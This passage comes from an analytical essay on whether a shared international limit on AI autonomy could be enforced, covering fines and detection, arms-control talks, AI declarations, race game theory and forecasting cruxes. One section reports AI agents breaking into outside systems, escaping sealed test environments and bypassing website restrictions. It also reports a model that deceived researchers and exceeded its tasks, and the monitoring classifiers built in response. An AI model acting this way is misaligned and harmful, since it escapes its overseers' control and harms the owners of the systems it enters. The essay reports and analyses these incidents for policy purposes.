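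If detection takes six months, the limit holds until the premium reaches $30 million a month. A premium that starts at $20 million and doubles every year as AI improves would reach that level in about seven months. Fixed fines can't keep up with that growth if the treaty takes years to renegotiate. Fines based on revenue would deter violations for longer, and the EU AI Act already sets its maximum fines partly as a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover.

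The formula also overstates deterrence, because it ignores what violators earn if they are never caught. If the uncaught 40% continue for two years, each of them gains $480 million. The average gain from cheating is then 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 480, or $264 million. The average fine is only 0.6 × 300, or $180 million, so a $300 million fine no longer deters anyone who cares only about money.

Mistakes by inspectors also weaken the limit. If they wrongly fine a share f of the companies that comply, the condition becomes (q − f)·F > g·T. With f at 25%, breaking the limit adds only $105 million in expected fines, less than the $120 million gain. A vague limit makes such mistakes more common, so a company that can't tell whether its coding agent is legal has less reason to comply.

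Governments are harder to deter than companies, since no court can collect a fine from a major power. Other countries would have to cut off that power's chips or trade, which would hurt them too, or drop the limit themselves. A government that believes the first country with a superhuman agent will dominate the rest may not be deterred by any realistic F.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a treaty on AI autonomy is the long effort to restrict weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

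Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to start negotiating rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

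The conference ended on November 21 without launching any negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegations weakened the text. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". In the early hours of Saturday, the draft still included a promise to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Russia objected again, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press reported the same outcome. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement while admitting that Guterres had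 hoped for a binding deal.

These talks are unusual because they aim to limit autonomy itself, but so far they have produced no limit. Pessimists can fairly draw a strong lesson from this, since the proposed line is much narrower than any line around agents in general, it has a clear moral purpose, and countries have discussed it for 14 years by Max Tegmark's count. But the talks failed because countries that want such weapons had a veto, not because inspectors couldn't tell a permitted drone from a forbidden one.

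Supporters could negotiate in a forum where no country has a veto, as Løvold recommends. Countries did this with land mines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only weak rules. More than 150 countries joined the resulting ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine. A limit on AI agents that the leading AI powers didn't join would probably be even harder to maintain, because its members would be giving up commercial products as well as weapons.

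### Laws and declarations on AI in general

The EU AI Act is binding and requires human oversight. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices.

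For most uses, this requires that somebody be able to intervene, but it doesn't limit what a system may do until somebody does. An agent could sort job applications for weeks without asking for approval. The Act comes closest to requiring human approval in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Most coding and research agents aren't on the high-risk list, so even full enforcement would hardly affect the agents that matter most in this dispute.

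In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the website of Finland's president. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They wrote that AI must remain under human control but proposed no limit on how autonomous a system may be.

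The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers, including France, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. LawZero was one of four civil-society groups that signed. The declaration remained open for endorsements, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

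The signers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. They named growing autonomy as one of the risks to evaluate. Developers also promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The commitment to outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate", and the text has no shared risk limits, deadlines or penalties. In the formula, the agreement might slightly raise q and reduce T for some dangerous behavior, but it leaves F at zero. The developers also acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards from open models, a problem close to that of scaffolds on private machines, but they didn't agree on a remedy.

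Guterres made the most ambitious request two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he asked countries to develop, within the next year, a global framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated in that speech his demand for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, so the legal limit he wants on autonomy applies only to the use of force.

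Guterres seems to understand the enforcement problem. He warned in September that voluntary pauses will not work if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But he leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to persuade governments that have so far agreed to much less.

Demand for limits is greater than these texts might suggest. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. A shared limit becomes possible when companies want a rule that binds all of them. Still, as of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limited the autonomy of AI systems in general, and nearly all the measures on offer dealt with testing,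 reporting and the ability to intervene.

Testing could turn into a limit, though. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug without banning a whole kind of chemistry. Similarly, if a future institution tested how well models work as agents and could block their release, its pass mark would limit their autonomy. That limit wouldn't cover scaffolds that people build after the release.

### Why other technologies are a mixed guide

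People who think restraint is possible have some good examples. In 1995, members of the same weapons convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies had deployed them widely. By 2023, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared. Guterres often cites aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he says people trust because governments held the makers to account.

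The Montreal Protocol of 1987 may be the most relevant precedent. It phased out nearly all production of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, even though they were useful and profitable. It helped a lot that companies such as DuPont could develop substitutes. Non-agentic AI could be the substitute in an agreement on agents. If tools did 95% of what agents do, g would be small, and even modest inspections and fines might be enough. Bengio's hope that safer AI will make limits easier to negotiate therefore fits the formula well.

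Pessimists reply that most successful bans covered things that were not very valuable or were hard to make. Blinding lasers had no large civilian market. Enriching uranium takes specialized plants, while an agent can be a short script and a file of weights that anyone can easily copy. AI may have more in common with biological weapons, for which a few people in an ordinary laboratory can do a lot. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had helped sponsor it, went on to run an enormous secret weapons program.

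AI also changes faster than treaties do. METR's time horizons have grown so quickly that a limit based on what agents could do in early 2025 would have been out of date before anyone signed it.

These differences most weaken the case for a limit on every agent. Training the largest models still takes scarce chips and huge amounts of electricity, and in that respect it resembles enriching uranium. The nuclear and chemical precedents therefore support a limit on a few giant projects much more than a limit on scaffolds.

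### What would settle it

Governments could measure much of this before they sign a treaty. They could ask some volunteer companies to hide forbidden training runs and scaffolds among their normal work, while other companies complied. Inspectors who didn't know which were which would search for violations. The exercise would give estimates of q, T and the false-alarm rate f for each possible limit. If inspectors found 90% of the hidden training runs within a month but only 5% of the scaffolds, negotiators would know to limit training runs rather than scaffolds.

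A binding limit that covered the leading AI countries and gave inspectors access to their data centers would be much stronger evidence for the optimists than any declaration. It would also have to survive its first detected breach, and there are two quite different historical examples of this.

In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, had been rising for about five years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell sharply within about a year. The breach was slow to be detected, but it didn't destroy the agreement banning the gas. It helped that CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it.

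Nuclear inspections worked faster in North Korea, but the penalty was too small and came too late. In 1992 inspectors found that the country's samples didn't match the amount of plutonium it had declared. When they asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN imposed broad sanctions only in 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

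The test of a shared limit on AI autonomy would be a breach by an important company in a powerful country. If the company lost access to chips within weeks, others would have good reason to believe the limit would be enforced. But if officials spent a year arguing about whether its scaffold counted as an agent, every competitor would learn that it could break the rule for at least a year without penalty.

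## How rivals behave when one side holds back

Without a binding limit, a company that wants to hold back has to guess what its competitors will do. Whether restraint makes sense then depends on how much the company could gain by deploying agents and how much it fears the result.

### Two companies, two choices

Suppose two AI companies each choose between restraint (selling only tools) and deploying agents. If both choose restraint, each earns 10 units a year. A company that deploys alone earns 4 more from the autonomy premium. Its restrained rival earns 6 less, because it loses customers but still has to pay for its chips and staff. If both deploy, neither takes customers from the other. Each company that deploys also adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each company 100, which lowers the expected earnings of each by 1.

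| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 10 each | Company 3, rival 13 |
| Company deploys | Company 13, rival 3 | 8 each |

The company does better by deploying, whether its rival holds back (13 instead of 10) or deploys (8 instead of 3). The rival faces the same choice, so both deploy and each ends up with 8 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

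Now suppose both companies put the added risk at 5%. Deploying against a restrained rival yields 9, less than the 10 from mutual restraint, so neither has a reason to deploy first. But if the rival deploys, restraint yields −1 and deploying yields 0. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Restraint can last if each side trusts the other. With these numbers, a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. At a risk of 4.2%, it would have to be 90% sure.

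| Added risk | Gain from deploying alone | Rival's loss | If the rival restrains | If the rival deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 6 | Deploy (13 against 10) | Deploy (8 against 3) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 4 | 6 | Restrain (10 against 9) | Deploy (0 against −1) | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 8 | 12 | Deploy (13 against 10) | Deploy (0 against −7) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8% | 4 | 6 | Restrain (10 against 6) | Restrain (−4 against −6) | Restraint always pays |

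A company could therefore come to believe that agents are five times as dangerous as it had thought and still deploy them, because they have also become twice as profitable. The company also counts only its own losses. If a disaster destroyed a company worth 100 units and did 10,000 units of damage to everyone else, the loss in the table would still be 100 units.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the prisoner's dilemma as the view of people who favor racing, then dispute it. They think racing is riskier and less rewarding than its supporters assume, and they argue that it makes opponents more likely to race. In the first table, if deploying makes a restrained rival deploy too, the company gets 13 only temporarily, and its lasting choice is between 10 and 8. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, to which Aguirre contributed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues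 (2026) argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

How long the 13 lasts depends on how fast the rival responds. In the 1% case, a company that breaks ranks earns 3 extra a year until its rival responds, then 2 less a year than it would have under mutual restraint. If the response takes one year, the company has lost its whole gain after two and a half years, and if it takes three, after seven and a half. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a similar delay, between when a company develops abilities internally and when it deploys them. Rivals can't respond to abilities they can't see, so a longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead in secret and makes it more tempting to abandon a mutual slowdown.

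Trust is also harder with more players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on AGI in 37 countries. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59%. Few of the 72 programs could build a leading model, though, so the number of rivals whose restraint matters is much smaller.

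People seem to react to rivals in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but built up a risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk didn't fully explain these choices; early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind also mattered. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so we can learn more from the experiment about the fear of losing than about a shared disaster.

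### The race to the precipice

Companies can also cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

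If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

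When μ is 1.5 and e, the teams' dislike of each other, is 1, the chance of disaster is 25% for two teams and 70% for five. Halving e to 0.5 lowers the chance to zero for two teams and 40% for five. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skipping precautions then has less effect on who wins.

Surprisingly, information about capability makes disaster more likely. For two teams with e at 1 and μ at 1.5, the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 50% if each team knows its own capability, and to 52% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

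AI companies constantly publish benchmark scores and the leaders are close together, which is the dangerous case. This seems to favor keeping capabilities secret, but in a stag hunt a company still needs to know whether its rival is holding back. The rival could prove that it had stopped a training run without revealing how good the model was.

The model has one race with one winner, while real companies sell new products every few months and can react to each other. It also treats every precaution as a handicap, but some precautions improve the product, and a company has reason to take those even if it doesn't trust its rivals.

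### When agents entered other people's systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies entered real computer systems without permission. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases of Claude models doing this during cybersecurity tests, after an outside firm's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment. Meta and Google later confirmed break-ins by their models, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

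Anthropic concluded in September that Claude's behavior was misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and they did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Bengio blames imitation and reward for this kind of misbehavior.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests too. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that watches for escape attempts during tests, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had resumed.

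OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, adds in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company began monitoring everything its Astra model did, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment test before wider internal use.

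Another problem emerged in October, when Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and promised better monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behavior, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

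The companies mostly responded with more monitoring and some short pauses in research. They did not sell fewer agents. Anthropic's new rules for testers don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Also in August, it stopped asking most new Claude Code users to approve each action. Anthropic is repairing its reinforcement learning rather than giving it up. In the spring, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewarding cheating, and brought those back after fixing them.

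That freeze was fairly expensive. Around the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. METR still judged in October that the company's progress over the past year had about doubled in pace. A company can apparently hold back for a month without falling behind, though this freeze didn't stop training.

The incidents led to more use of one kind of non-agentic AI, the guardrail. Anthropic's new classifier is a guardrail much like the one LawZero wants to build.

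### The 50 days without GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back more than once in 2026. On August 7, it said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. It said it would slow development until the right safeguards were ready (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra went on sale about a month later.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected the model to be much better at tasks without human help, but in testing it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The decision is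 probably about as direct a test of the autonomy premium as a company will offer, because OpenAI was giving up a better agent.

The restraint lasted 50 days. On November 17, after fixing or replacing an earlier agent, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI advertises them in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* for professional work, coding and operating a computer. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Rojas (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

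In a pure prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI should have released the model in September. A stag hunt could explain why it didn't, but so could the risk to OpenAI itself. An agent that deceives its own users is a bad product, and OpenAI would have faced most of the complaints and lawsuits. A seller will hold back a flawed product if the flaw would cost it more than the sale is worth, even if it expects every rival to go ahead.

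The rivals did go ahead. On October 23 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it showed some restraint by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement. The change did not make the model less of an agent. Twelve days later Moonshot published the weights, so anyone with the right data could try to train the missing skills back in.

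### What it cost Anthropic to refuse

Anthropic's dispute with the US defense department is the clearest case of a company refusing to let its AI act without human control. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

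Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the broader terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

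OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’*). The deal gave the Pentagon another supplier almost immediately, which greatly weakened any pressure Anthropic's refusal might have exerted. The deal alone doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted the uses Anthropic had refused.

The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. A Pentagon official replied that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under another law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds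 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained AI might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has since asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It was suing over that harm, so it had an incentive to estimate high, but even a fraction of that amount would be a large loss over two contract clauses. The first table assumes that a restrained company loses customers because they prefer agents. In this case the US government, itself a customer, punished the company for its restraint and tried to make other customers leave too.

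Still, Anthropic has kept its position for more than nine months, far longer than any of the pauses. It argues that AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it may also gain staff and customers who like the stand. But its restraint is narrow, since it went on selling agents for nearly everything else.

### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump's statements about AI changed several times during the fall. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later, he announced a new task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements"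 needed careful management but that the United States opposed any robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

The remark about China comes closest to stag-hunt reasoning, because it makes American restraint depend on what China does. But remarks alone would not be enough for Beijing to rely on that restraint. A Chinese official who needed to be 90% sure of it would not become that confident after hearing four different positions in ten weeks.

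China's official language on AI has moved toward greater concern about safety. On November 3 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

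If Chinese leaders believe the essay, they now think the risk is higher, and that change turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a government can also publish such warnings to encourage a rival to slow down. Chinese companies still released agents that month, despite the essay and the planned laws.

The US government has so far put more effort into slowing China than into slowing itself. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American AI chips abroad because they couldn't import them. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, data centers that supply significant computing power to these companies need a license for such chips (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

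In the table, the rule reduces what the United States loses by holding back, since a rival with fewer chips can't take as much advantage. If the rule cut that loss from 6 to 4.5, restraint would be the better American choice at a 5% risk, whatever China did. The rule could therefore allow more time for caution, though nobody would have to use the time that way. It may also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which in their model makes both sides less careful.

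### How long a lead lasts

A leader that holds back also has to worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. An Epoch estimate from 2024 was about a year, though it used different benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highest among them on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

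At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, if the best closed agents can handle 27-hour tasks, open models three months behind would manage about 15 hours, and those a year behind fewer than 3. If every closed developer froze its agents today and open models kept improving at the same rate, the open models would catch up in three months or a year, depending on the gap. After that, a customer who wanted a stronger agent could download an open one.

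The real period could be longer, because some open models learn by copying the outputs of closed ones. As Shen and colleagues noted, imitation mostly limits a model to the level of the agent it copies, so if the leader stops improving its models, its followers have nothing better to copy. The chip rule could extend the period further. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to the restricted chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

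But developers have this much time only if all the closed ones hold back together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, so either company would have almost no lead if it held back alone. OpenAI's 50 days were a little over half of a three-month lag, but its customers could have switched to Claude on the first day.

### Two ways to read 2026

Pessimists can point out that nearly every pause was short and ended with a more capable agent. The companies held back particular models, tests or training runs until they had better safeguards, and none offered a non-agentic tool instead. The one company that refused a whole category of autonomous action lost the Pentagon as a customer, and a rival signed a contract within hours. If companies behave this way after their own agents have broken into other people's systems, it is hard to see what would make them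 switch to non-agentic AI voluntarily.

Optimists can reply that the payoffs have begun to change. A company about to go public shelved a flagship agent, and two competitors paused parts of their training in the same month. Lehane wants OpenAI to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, including rules for when development should slow or stop. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible, and some of its leaders and many of its employees signed a letter asking for more coordination. Seeking such assurances makes more sense in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, where promises are of little use.

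However, companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for a binding rule, since both would earn 10 instead of 8, so we can't infer from their requests which game they are in. Their unilateral conduct is better evidence. So far, it fits a world in which a company bears enough of the risk of its own bad release to justify a few weeks' delay. That risk gives companies much more reason to build safer agents than to stop building agents.

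### Whether customers leave and rivals follow

OpenAI's 50 days could already provide some evidence. Billing records would show whether businesses moved agent work from OpenAI to its competitors faster after September 28 than in the weeks before. But GPT-6 Astra was on sale throughout, so customers who stayed may only have been willing to wait for an upgrade.

A company would learn much more by withholding its best agent for six months while selling the same model as an adviser. If it lost 5% of its revenue, and a rival with agents gained no more than that, the 4 and the 6 in the first table would both fall to 0.5 or less. Restraint would then be the better choice for any company that put the risk above 0.5%, even if it didn't trust its rivals at all. If the company lost half its revenue, restraint would be the better choice only if it trusted its rivals a great deal or put the risk above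 5%.

A rival would be following another company's restraint only if it held back a model it was otherwise ready to sell. Companies could make such restraint easy to check by publishing, before they test a model, which results would stop its release. If one company then withheld an agent because of a test result, outsiders could see whether a second company with the same result also withheld its agent, or released it and took the first company's customers.

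## How the disagreements combine and which matters most

Some answers make other questions irrelevant. If agents turned out to be barely more useful than tools, for example, it would hardly matter whether governments could enforce a treaty on autonomy. Counting how many cruxes each side wins would therefore be misleading. Researchers have a way to measure how much one question matters, and a small model can show how several questions combine.

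### Measuring a crux

The method starts with an event that people could observe within a few years. Each person estimates how likely it is, then forecasts the larger outcome twice, once assuming it happens and once assuming it doesn't.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast will rise to 28% if it can and fall to 15.7% if it can't. She therefore expects her forecast to move by about 5.6 percentage points on average, which makes this question fairly informative for her.

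A question can be informative for both sides without bringing them closer together. To measure convergence, the researchers calculate the gap between two people's forecasts if an event happens and if it doesn't, then weight the two gaps by the probability of each outcome. The two people usually disagree about these probabilities too, so the researchers take the geometric mean of their odds. If one person gives the event a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) and the other gives it 50% (1 to 1), the combined odds are 1 to 3, or 25%.

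### How little the two sides moved

Rosenberg and colleagues tried this with 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The participants debated online and in about 35 moderated calls, and together with the researchers they listed about 250 possible cruxes. They then made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four questions.

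The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but half of those who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the political reaction to AI that spring. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that leading AI systems could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The gap between a typical pair of participants was 22.7 points. It would grow to about 30 if the answer were yes and shrink to about 19 if it were no, so learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Most of that reduction would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if no group found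 these abilities. Skeptics would become much more worried if a group did find them, but the median skeptic gave this a 1% chance.

The two sides would respond differently to some other developments. If several respected alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median forecast would drop to 6%, while the skeptics' median wouldn't change. Progress in many AI abilities would also affect the forecasts surprisingly little. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved novel math problems by 2030 and about 24% if it didn't, and the skeptics' forecasts hardly differed between the two cases. Going by these forecasts, this year's mathematical results shouldn't have changed many participants' minds.

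These forecasts were also unstable. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe rose to 37% when they spent ten minutes on a scenario in which AI killed increasing numbers of people in two events. It fell to 17% when they spent an hour on the scenario, perhaps because some expected such warnings to provoke a strong response.

The lack of convergence isn't unusual. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament didn't materially move either side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

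The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel asked about autonomous AI more directly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. For the end of 2026, both groups predicted task lengths of between three and four hours. METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed.

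The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reported a second survey in the spring. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI was still just a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI by then matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks. This is only a rough comparison of tools with agents, because the scenarios differ in capability as well as autonomy and neither fits a superhuman predictor. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. That is mildly encouraging for a shared limit, though blocking one release is much easier than enforcing a limit on every rival.

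### Five answers in one formula

None of these questions asks whether non-agentic AI could replace agents. The study also didn't ask for forecasts conditional on several events at once, so it can't show how cruxes combine. The institute has since tested a method that connects questions in a simplified network of probabilities, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conditional Trees*. A much simpler version is enough to show how this dispute works. It needs five probabilities:

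- k: non-agentic AI stays non-agentic.
- s: the autonomy premium is small, counting both the cost of human approval and anything a system gains by learning from its actions.
- t: tools do the important tasks well enough even if the premium is large.
- c: a shared limit on autonomy holds.
- r: the rivals that matter comply with it.

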